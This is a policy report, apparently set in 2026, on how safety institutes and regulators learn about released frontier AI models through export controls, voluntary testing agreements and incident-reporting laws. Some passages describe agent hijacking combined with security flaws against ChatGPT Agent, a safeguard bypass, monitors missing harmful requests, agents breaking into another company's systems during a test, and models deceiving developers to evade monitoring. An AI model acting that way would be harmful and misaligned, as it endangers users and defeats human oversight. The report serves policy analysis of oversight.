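Their best candidate was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report on model testing, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Part of the Act lets the government collect information from companies, including by inspecting their books and property. Ball and Frazier argue that this power is meant for finding weak points in defence supply chains, and that using it to make a company hand over an AI model would go too far. Biden's use of the law suggests that a future president might still try to use it on AI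 developers, at least to demand written reports.

The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, has a much stronger power through export controls. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). As worded, the order would also have shut out British testers at UK AISI.

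The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

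The legal basis was disputed too. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of technology, particularly because the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government would probably reply that a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, because some individual answers might count as controlled technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

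The models came back on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions*. The government had ended public use of two models worldwide with one letter, but it still did not know how people had been using them. It had learned of the weakness from a company, and Anthropic held the records that might have settled the argument. Those records could have shown, for example, whether anyone other than the tester had used the same technique and what they had done with it. While the models were offline, there was also no new use to study.

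The Commerce Department could, in principle, use its power to stop a model to monitor it as well. Export licences can carry conditions, so the department might allow a model back on the market only if its developer sent regular reports. Exporters must also keep records of their transactions and produce them on request. The department could use this requirement to find out who had used a model remotely, but it would first have to win the legal argument that remote use counts as an export. It would also learn little from records of who received access about what those people asked.

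The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has a power better suited to gathering information. It can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking how they measured and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an order produces answers at one point in time, and the FTC's remit would make it poorly suited to investigating biological weapons.

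States have their own powers. California's attorney general, for example, can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of the state's frontier AI law, including failure to report a critical safety incident. CAISI cannot bring such a case and has no role in deciding whether to bring one.

### Asia and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the Minister of Science and ICT investigate companies. If the minister receives a complaint or suspects that a company has broken certain duties on safety, transparency or "high-impact" AI, officials can demand documents and enter business premises to inspect records. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. The safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

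The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a large developer. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Companies may therefore comply with the minister's orders mainly to stay on good terms with the government. South Korea's AI Safety Institute does research and evaluation and does not have these powers.

Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. The law expects companies to cooperate but sets no fines for those that do not, so Japan's institute cannot use it to force a developer to share its records. Other Japanese laws, such as the one on personal data, still apply to AI companies.

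China's regulators have broad powers over AI services offered to the public. Under the 2023 rules for generative AI, a company under inspection must explain its training data and algorithms and provide the technical support and data that officials need. The authorities can order corrections and suspend a service. The officials involved must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but these need not contain full conversations.

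Together these rules probably give Chinese regulators more access to usage data than the AI Office has, if they ask for it. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. In practice, Chinese regulators also could not reach a Chinese open-weight model running on a server in Paris.

Canada's institute has no investigative powers. A proposed AI law would have let a minister demand records and order audits, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The Privacy Commissioner can compel evidence when investigating how a company, including an AI developer, handles personal information. But the commissioner's concern is privacy, so the office would not normally investigate a model's role in an attack on a power station.

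### The powers compared

The table covers the main powers over AI models and services. It leaves out general regulators such as the FTC and the privacy authorities.

| Body | Demand documents | Demand access to a model | Order changes | Fine | Order withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office: general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
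| EU AI Office: products built on the developer's own model | Yes, and can inspect premises | Yes, to the product | Yes | Yes, including daily penalties | Yes |
| UK AISI | No | No | No | No | No |
| CAISI | No | No | No | No | No |
| US Commerce Department: export controls | Export records | No clear power | As a condition of a licence | Yes, for export violations | Had this effect in June 2026; legal basis disputed |
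| South Korea's science minister | Yes, and can inspect premises | No express power | Yes | Up to 30 million won | Can order a company to stop a violation |
| Japan's government, under its AI law | Can ask | Can ask | Advice only | No | No |
| China's regulators | Yes | Can require technical support and data | Yes | Under other laws | Can suspend a service |
| Canada's institute | No | No | No | No | No |

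## What do voluntary agreements give an institute after release?

UK AISI and CAISI have no compulsory powers, so they depend on agreements with developers. These agreements mostly concern testing, some of which can continue after release. None of the published texts commits a developer to share users' conversations with an institute or to warn it when something goes wrong. Several of the texts are secret, though, and may contain more.

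Anyone can pay to use a released model, so an institute could test one without an agreement. But a researcher who spends weeks trying to make a public chatbot explain how to build a weapon may well lose the account. An agreement lets the testers continue this work. It may also give them a version without safeguards, a description of the filters, and access to engineers who will answer questions.

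### What CAISI's agreements cover

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum with each company that gives the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

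On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under "updated MOUs". All these agreements have been announced, but their texts are not public.

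According to NIST, the agreements allow "post-deployment assessment" and support information-sharing and testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. "Post-deployment assessment" could mean that CAISI repeats its tests on the public version of a model, perhaps after an update, or that it studies actual misuse using the developer's records. The first reading fits the announcement better, because the rest of it is about evaluation. NIST did not say how many of CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations took place after release.

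Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also describes its agreement with CAISI in terms of testing. The company plans to work with CAISI on better ways to provoke unexpected behaviour and find routes to misuse, including shared datasets and procedures. The document does not mention giving CAISI usage data or reporting incidents.

### The British memoranda

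The British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all from 2025. They are short and have no legal force, and most of their text covers subjects other than safety, such as public services, scientific research and data centres.

Google DeepMind made the firmest commitments. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts for 36 months, the company will give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. It will also exchange technical information about the models' abilities and "real-world impacts", including economic effects and emerging security risks. This could cover some of what an institute would want to know after release, but the memorandum does not specify how often the company will share it or in how much detail.

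Of the four agreements, only Anthropic's mentions usage data. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the data come from the company's Economic Index, which publishes statistics on the work people use Claude for. The government wants to use them to understand how AI is entering the economy. They would be of little use for finding a criminal, and because they are public, other governments can read them too. Anthropic's April memorandum with the Australian Government (2026) also draws on the index, with particular attention to mining, farming, healthcare and finance.

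The other two agreements are more tentative. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) uses the same words about research with UK AISI on safeguards and changing risks. Cohere does firmly promise access to its models, but that access is for researchers on government fellowships.

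The UK AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, but the text of the agreement has not been published. The institute's short statement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots interact with people "in sensitive contexts". That research might require real users' conversations, or the institute might recruit volunteers.

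The table separates four things an institute might want. "Unknown" means that the text is unpublished and the announcements do not settle the question.

| Agreement | Access to the model | Information about safeguards | Usage data | Notice of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, since renegotiated | Before and after release, in the original terms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
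| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Before release, with assessment afterwards | Unknown, though developers often supply models with safeguards removed | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK with Anthropic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, beyond joint work to reduce risks | Economic Index only | Absent |
| UK with Cohere | For research fellows | Possible joint research | Absent | Absent |
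| UK with OpenAI | Not mentioned | Possible joint work | Absent | Absent |
| UK with Google DeepMind | Promised | Not mentioned, beyond joint research | Information on "real-world impacts" | Absent |
| UK with Microsoft | Testing planned; terms unknown | Testing planned; terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

UK AISI may receive more access or data than its memorandums with companies promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let the institute test their models, although neither memorandum promises access. OpenAI's memorandum refers to an "existing partnership" with the institute, which may have its own terms. Beaumont also wrote that a research partnership with Google DeepMind included "shared data access", but did not specify which data. Google DeepMind's memorandum rules out exchanging personal data unless the two sides sign a further agreement, so UK AISI could not receive Gemini users' conversations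 under the memorandum alone.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump added another voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks agencies to design a framework under which developers can show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well they can carry out or assist cyber-attacks. A model that is unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the framework.

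Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government's 30 days would begin at the end of January and finish before the banks had used the model. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days.

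The order does not provide for access after release, repeated tests when a model changes, usage data or incident reports. Two of its other provisions concern events after release. The first sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. Officials might learn from it about weaknesses that AI models have found in a bank's software, but it isn't designed to identify who has been using the models to look for them. The second directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking. Prosecutors can seek a developer's records for a particular case, but only once they know about the crime.

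The framework itself might go further. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said the framework was complete by the August deadline. The next day, staff discussed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to give the details only to participating companies, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access to models.

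The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to provide key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so outsiders cannot tell whether any part of the framework applies after release.

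One release in the summer gave the government a chance to learn from early use. On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. The general release followed on 9 July. Officials could have spent those 13 days asking these partners what they had seen the model do, which is much easier than finding out from millions of anonymous users, but it is not public whether they did.

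### Flaws that joint testing has found

The best-documented case of an institute finding a flaw in a released product involves ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and other programs. OpenAI released it in July 2025 and in September described CAISI's tests of it. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version.

CAISI's testers found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and treats as instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems available to the agent during that session and to impersonate the user on websites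 where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

This is a strong example of what cooperation can achieve after release. CAISI's knowledge of the system helped it find a weakness that OpenAI's staff had underestimated, and the company had an obvious interest in fixing it. But the test could not show whether a criminal had already used the same attack. Someone would have had to search OpenAI's records to find out.

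UK AISI focused on the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models that would not refuse requests and let them read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. The testers could therefore see why the monitor had missed a harmful request, while an ordinary user would see only the answer. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Similar research by CAISI, in partnership with UK AISI, also led Anthropic to improve its security, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

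Results from larger exercises are harder to interpret. Beaumont reports that UK AISI and the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in a test of AI agents. That total probably counts successful attacks, thousands of which could exploit the same weakness. The figure is good evidence that agents are easy to attack, but it doesn't show how many separate faults developers needed to fix or how many they fixed.

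Such work may become harder for outsiders to follow. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. CAISI can still tell a developer about a flaw privately, but a business using the product may never learn that it was exposed, and researchers cannot check whether the repair worked.

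### Do governments receive what developers tell each other?

Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under an agreement between companies that covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If OpenAI found a way round its own safeguards that also worked on Gemini, it could warn Google through the forum, but CAISI would not automatically hear about it. One of the companies would have to tell CAISI separately, perhaps under its own agreement with the centre.

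There is no public evidence that either institute routinely receives the forum's reports. The forum's 2026 plan to exchange information with more outside organisations could change this, although a member might reasonably hesitate to include governments, because a government that learns of a weakness might take the product off the market, while a competitor can use the report to check its own models. The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 after another company told it about a weakness.

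The forum could help even without passing on every report. An institute might learn from a monthly summary that three developers had seen the same new kind of attack, without learning who their customers were. The institute could then test other models against that attack. The summary would still cover only what members had noticed and chosen to share.

### The case for voluntary access

Governments can arrange voluntary access quickly. In May 2026 CAISI added three developers without waiting for Congress. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, supports a proposal by Ball and Frazier that developers share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new legislation and would avoid creating a legal "choke point" that a later administration could use for political ends. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have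 made the June order's review compulsory without relying on an existing law or getting a new one from Congress.

Supporters also worry about losing ground to China. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Voluntary cooperation may also be deeper, since a company that trusts its testers can show them unfinished safeguards and discuss weaknesses before it knows how serious they are. This is also possible under compulsion, and the EU's AI Office can demand as much access as a developer's own staff have, but a developer that fears a fine might send lawyers instead of engineers to meet the testers.

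In return, developers get help with testing. Microsoft argues that only institutes and their partner agencies have the expertise to test for threats to national security. For example, a company may not be able to judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, or to hire people who are allowed to know. Government scientists can check the advice in a classified setting.

These arguments are more convincing before release than after it. A developer preparing a launch wants to find flaws while they are easier to fix, and welcomes free help from government specialists. Once the model is on sale, telling the government about a serious misuse case could lead to bad publicity, lawsuits or an order to withdraw the model. The developer may still report the case out of responsibility, or because it expects the news to come out anyway. But it has less to gain from reporting than it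 did from pre-release testing, and the published agreements do not commit it to reporting.

### The case against relying on it

The developer can limit what the institute sees. It might give CAISI a model to attack but decline to say how often its filters fail in real use, and CAISI could not require it to. The developer can also stop cooperating. Google DeepMind's memorandum runs for three years but is not legally binding. A government can also interrupt access, as the White House reportedly did to UK AISI's access to American models for 17 days in September 2026. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

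Developers that never sign are a bigger problem. By May 2026 CAISI had announced agreements with five companies, not including Meta. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in the June order if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The riskiest developer might also be the least interested in joining. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing.

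Critics of the secrecy include people who disagree with each other about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised the decision to withhold the framework. Some of the testing has to be secret, because publishing the questions that expose hacking ability would help developers train models to pass and might help attackers. The reason for not telling the public which companies take part, or whether their duties end on the day of release, is less clear.

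Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI agreed to limit its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, and Conner thinks that action influenced OpenAI's decision. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the conditions, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

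If Conner is right, the threat of export controls may keep developers in voluntary agreements, which partly answers the worry that they will leave. But the threat also weakens the argument from trust. A company that expects to lose a product by being candid will probably answer the questions it gets and volunteer little else, and after release an institute depends heavily on what companies volunteer.

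Compulsory testing before release would not solve this. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as an example of a bill that would require such tests for certain models.

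## What must developers report in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to government, which none of the published voluntary agreements requires. The duty applies only after specified kinds of harm have happened, and developers can report only the incidents they discover.

### Who must report, and about what

Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). They must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The duty does not apply to a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model or to a business that builds a chatbot on it.

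The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

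The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of a serious incident. A malfunction, or any other incident involving an AI system, counts if it causes one of these things, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
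- serious harm to property or the environment

All of these are outcomes, so if a model gives someone accurate instructions for making a nerve agent and the police arrest that person before any harm is done, there has probably been no serious incident. The Code calls this a near miss. The developer does not have to file an incident report about it, even though a failed attack can reveal as much about a model's safeguards as a successful one.

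The definition is uneven. The item on fundamental rights has no minimum level of seriousness, so, read literally, it would cover an AI system rejecting a single job applicant in breach of discrimination law. The item on infrastructure is much narrower. A blackout that engineers repair within a day is arguably reversible, so it might count only if it also hurt people or damaged property.

The definition does not mention deliberate misuse but probably covers it, because "incident" is broader than "malfunction" and the Code requires developers to describe how anyone got round a model's safeguards. The definition concerns AI systems, while Article 55 concerns the models inside them. *Recital 115*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, mostly resolves this mismatch by applying the duty when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

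### The Code's deadlines and who accepted them

Article 55 does not say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Code does, for developers that have signed it.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
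| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. Under the Code, the developer must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so the developer has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin.

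The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but a breach is not one of the outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. Suppose someone uses a model to break into a company's network and copies its product designs but damages nothing. The model's developer could argue that there was no serious incident to report. The argument would be weaker if the intruder had copied customers' personal data, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

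Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Its first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

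A company that refuses to sign the Code must still report. If Meta offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, Article 55 applies to it as it does to OpenAI, but Meta has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta has no fixed deadline for reporting, so the AI Office would have to argue about whether a particular delay was "undue". The Code's deadlines would be an obvious benchmark, though they would not bind Meta.

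### The reporting template

In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. The form asks for the nine items that the Code requires, which the law firm act legal lists in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Dates | When the incident started and ended, or the best estimate |
| Harm | What harm resulted, and who suffered it |
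| Chain of events | What led to the incident, directly or indirectly |
| Model | Which model was involved |
| Evidence | What material shows the model's involvement |
| Response | What the developer has done or plans to do |
| Recommendation | What the developer thinks the authorities should do |
| Root cause | Which outputs contributed, what inputs produced them, and which safeguards failed |
| Patterns | Related findings from monitoring, such as data on near misses |

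The first report must include every field down to the recommendation. The root cause and the patterns can follow later, although they are probably the most useful fields for an institute trying to prevent a repeat. For example, they could show that the same trick had worked on the model 40 times before anyone was hurt.

Developers fill in the form to the best of their knowledge, say what they do not yet know, and redact details where other EU laws require it. As act legal points out, the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

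Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. A report could still lead to a formal request for information and eventually a fine. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

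### Model reports and monitoring after release

Signatories also send the AI Office information when nothing has gone wrong. Each gives the office its safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces risks. The company must also provide a Model Report by the day it releases a model, although the office can accept an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later.

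The Model Report describes how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. It also covers the model's safeguards, their limitations, and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Test results come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples show officials how the model behaved in the developer's tests, but not what customers ask it.

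A developer must update the report if it has reason to think that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. Reasons could include a near miss, new tools, or a large change in how people use the model. This gives the AI Office a second chance to learn about events that fall short of a serious incident. However, the developer decides whether a near miss is important enough, and the Code allows it a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change.

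Developers should update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is about as safe as a model the developer has already assessed. Frequent releases weaken the rule further, because a model may stop being among its developer's most capable after four months while businesses go on using it for two years. The AI Office might then hear little more about that model unless something went wrong.

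The Code also requires "appropriate" monitoring from a model's release until its retirement. Its suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and searching known malware and public forums for signs that the model was used. Developers must consider these suggestions but need not adopt all of them. They must, however, monitor the model inside their own products. OpenAI, for example, must monitor how its models behave in ChatGPT, but the Code has no equivalent rule for apps built by other companies.

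Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to a released model and to its version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, so the AI Office may learn about a weakness from someone other than the developer.

The developer keeps most of what its own monitoring produces. The AI Office sees the parts included in a Model Report or an incident report. The Code does not provide for a monthly count of banned accounts, for example, or a regular sample of flagged conversations.

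### Models that are not on the market

These duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) also puts this work outside the Act's scope. If an unreleased agent escaped a laboratory test and damaged a hospital's computers, its developer could argue that the Act did not require it to report the incident.

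Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but an agent's accidental escape may not qualify. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory.

A model can count as being on the market even if its developer uses it only internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a developer used an unreleased model to decide which European customers' accounts to close, the model would probably count. Purely internal uses that meet neither condition are exempt, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend this exemption to systemic-risk models.

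Recital 115 mentions the "development" of a model as well as its use, and the Code requires incident reporting along the "entire model lifecycle". Both suggest that some events before release should be reportable. But a recital can only help to interpret the articles, and the Code is voluntary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones might not be.

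### Separate rules for high-risk products

Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the company that provides the system must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. The company generally has up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55, so a developer of both a model and a high-risk product would need to follow two sets of instructions.

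For industries that have their own reporting rules, Article 73 adds only a duty to report incidents that violate fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and violations of privacy as examples from finance. A bank would report a major computer failure under the financial rules instead.

The draft guidance also drew criticism for treating each incident as the failure of a single AI system. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that some of the most serious risks come from interactions between systems. For instance, two companies' purchasing agents might bid against each other until a hospital could no longer afford a medicine, even though each agent worked as intended. It would be unclear which company should report the incident.

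Article 73 currently has little to apply to. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into other products to 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 55 remains in force.

### A hypothetical attack on a hospital

Suppose in February 2027 someone uses a released systemic-risk model to find a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and write a program that encrypts files. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer has signed the Code. On 1 March the attacker locks the hospital out of its patient records. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals for nine days, and one of the patients they carry dies.

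The hospital reports first, and under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules it must normally send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It also has 72 hours to tell the privacy regulator about a breach of patients' data. The maker of the remote-access software may have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that the first filing may become the official record, and that authorities may judge later filings against it. In this case, the hospital would not mention an AI model in its first filing, because it has no way of knowing that one was involved.

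The developer has nothing to report until it learns that its model was involved. On 12 April the police find the model's answers on the attacker's laptop and contact the developer. The first report is due by 14 April if the disruption was irreversible, by 17 April for the cybersecurity breach, and by 22 April for the death. The hospital recovered its records, so the two-day limit may not apply, but a cautious developer would meet it anyway. Even then, the AI Office would learn of the model's role on 14 April, 44 days after the attack.

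The next update would be due by 12 May. If the developer resolved the incident on 1 June, its final report, including the root cause, would be due by 31 July, five months after the attack. A developer that had not signed the Code would have to report without undue delay, but these deadlines would not apply to it. Article 73 would probably not require anyone to report, because a general-purpose chatbot used by a criminal is not normally a high-risk system.

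All of this depends on the police finding the laptop. Otherwise the developer has some requests that could have come from a security consultant, the hospital has locked computers, and nobody has a reason to connect the requests to the hospital.

The developer might also be unable to complete the form after the police call. If it keeps ordinary conversations for 30 days, it will have deleted the attacker's February requests by the end of March, unless its software flagged them. The Code requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this requirement does not cover every conversation that might later prove relevant. The developer may never learn whether the patient would have survived the shorter journey, because that depends on medical evidence the hospital may not be free to share. It also may not know whether the attacker used other companies' models for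 part of the work.

If the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would have no records of the requests. The developer would still have to report the incident once it learned of the model's involvement, but its account of the root cause would depend on what the police were willing to share.

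## What must developers report under American state laws and in Asia?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to report the most serious AI incidents to a state agency. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three set a higher threshold for reporting than the EU's AI Act. The developer in the hospital example would probably have nothing to report in any of the three states. In South Korea and Japan, the duties to report individual incidents mostly concern networks and personal data. China goes further and requires AI companies to report users who break the law.

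### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required annual outside audits, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large ones, so a start-up with less revenue would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

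Any of these four events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

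The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

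These definitions exclude some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California, although the thieves could then run the model without safeguards. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft. A nerve agent attack that injured 40 people would probably not have to be reported to California either, even if a model had given expert help. The hospital attack is excluded both because it killed only one person and because a human directed it.

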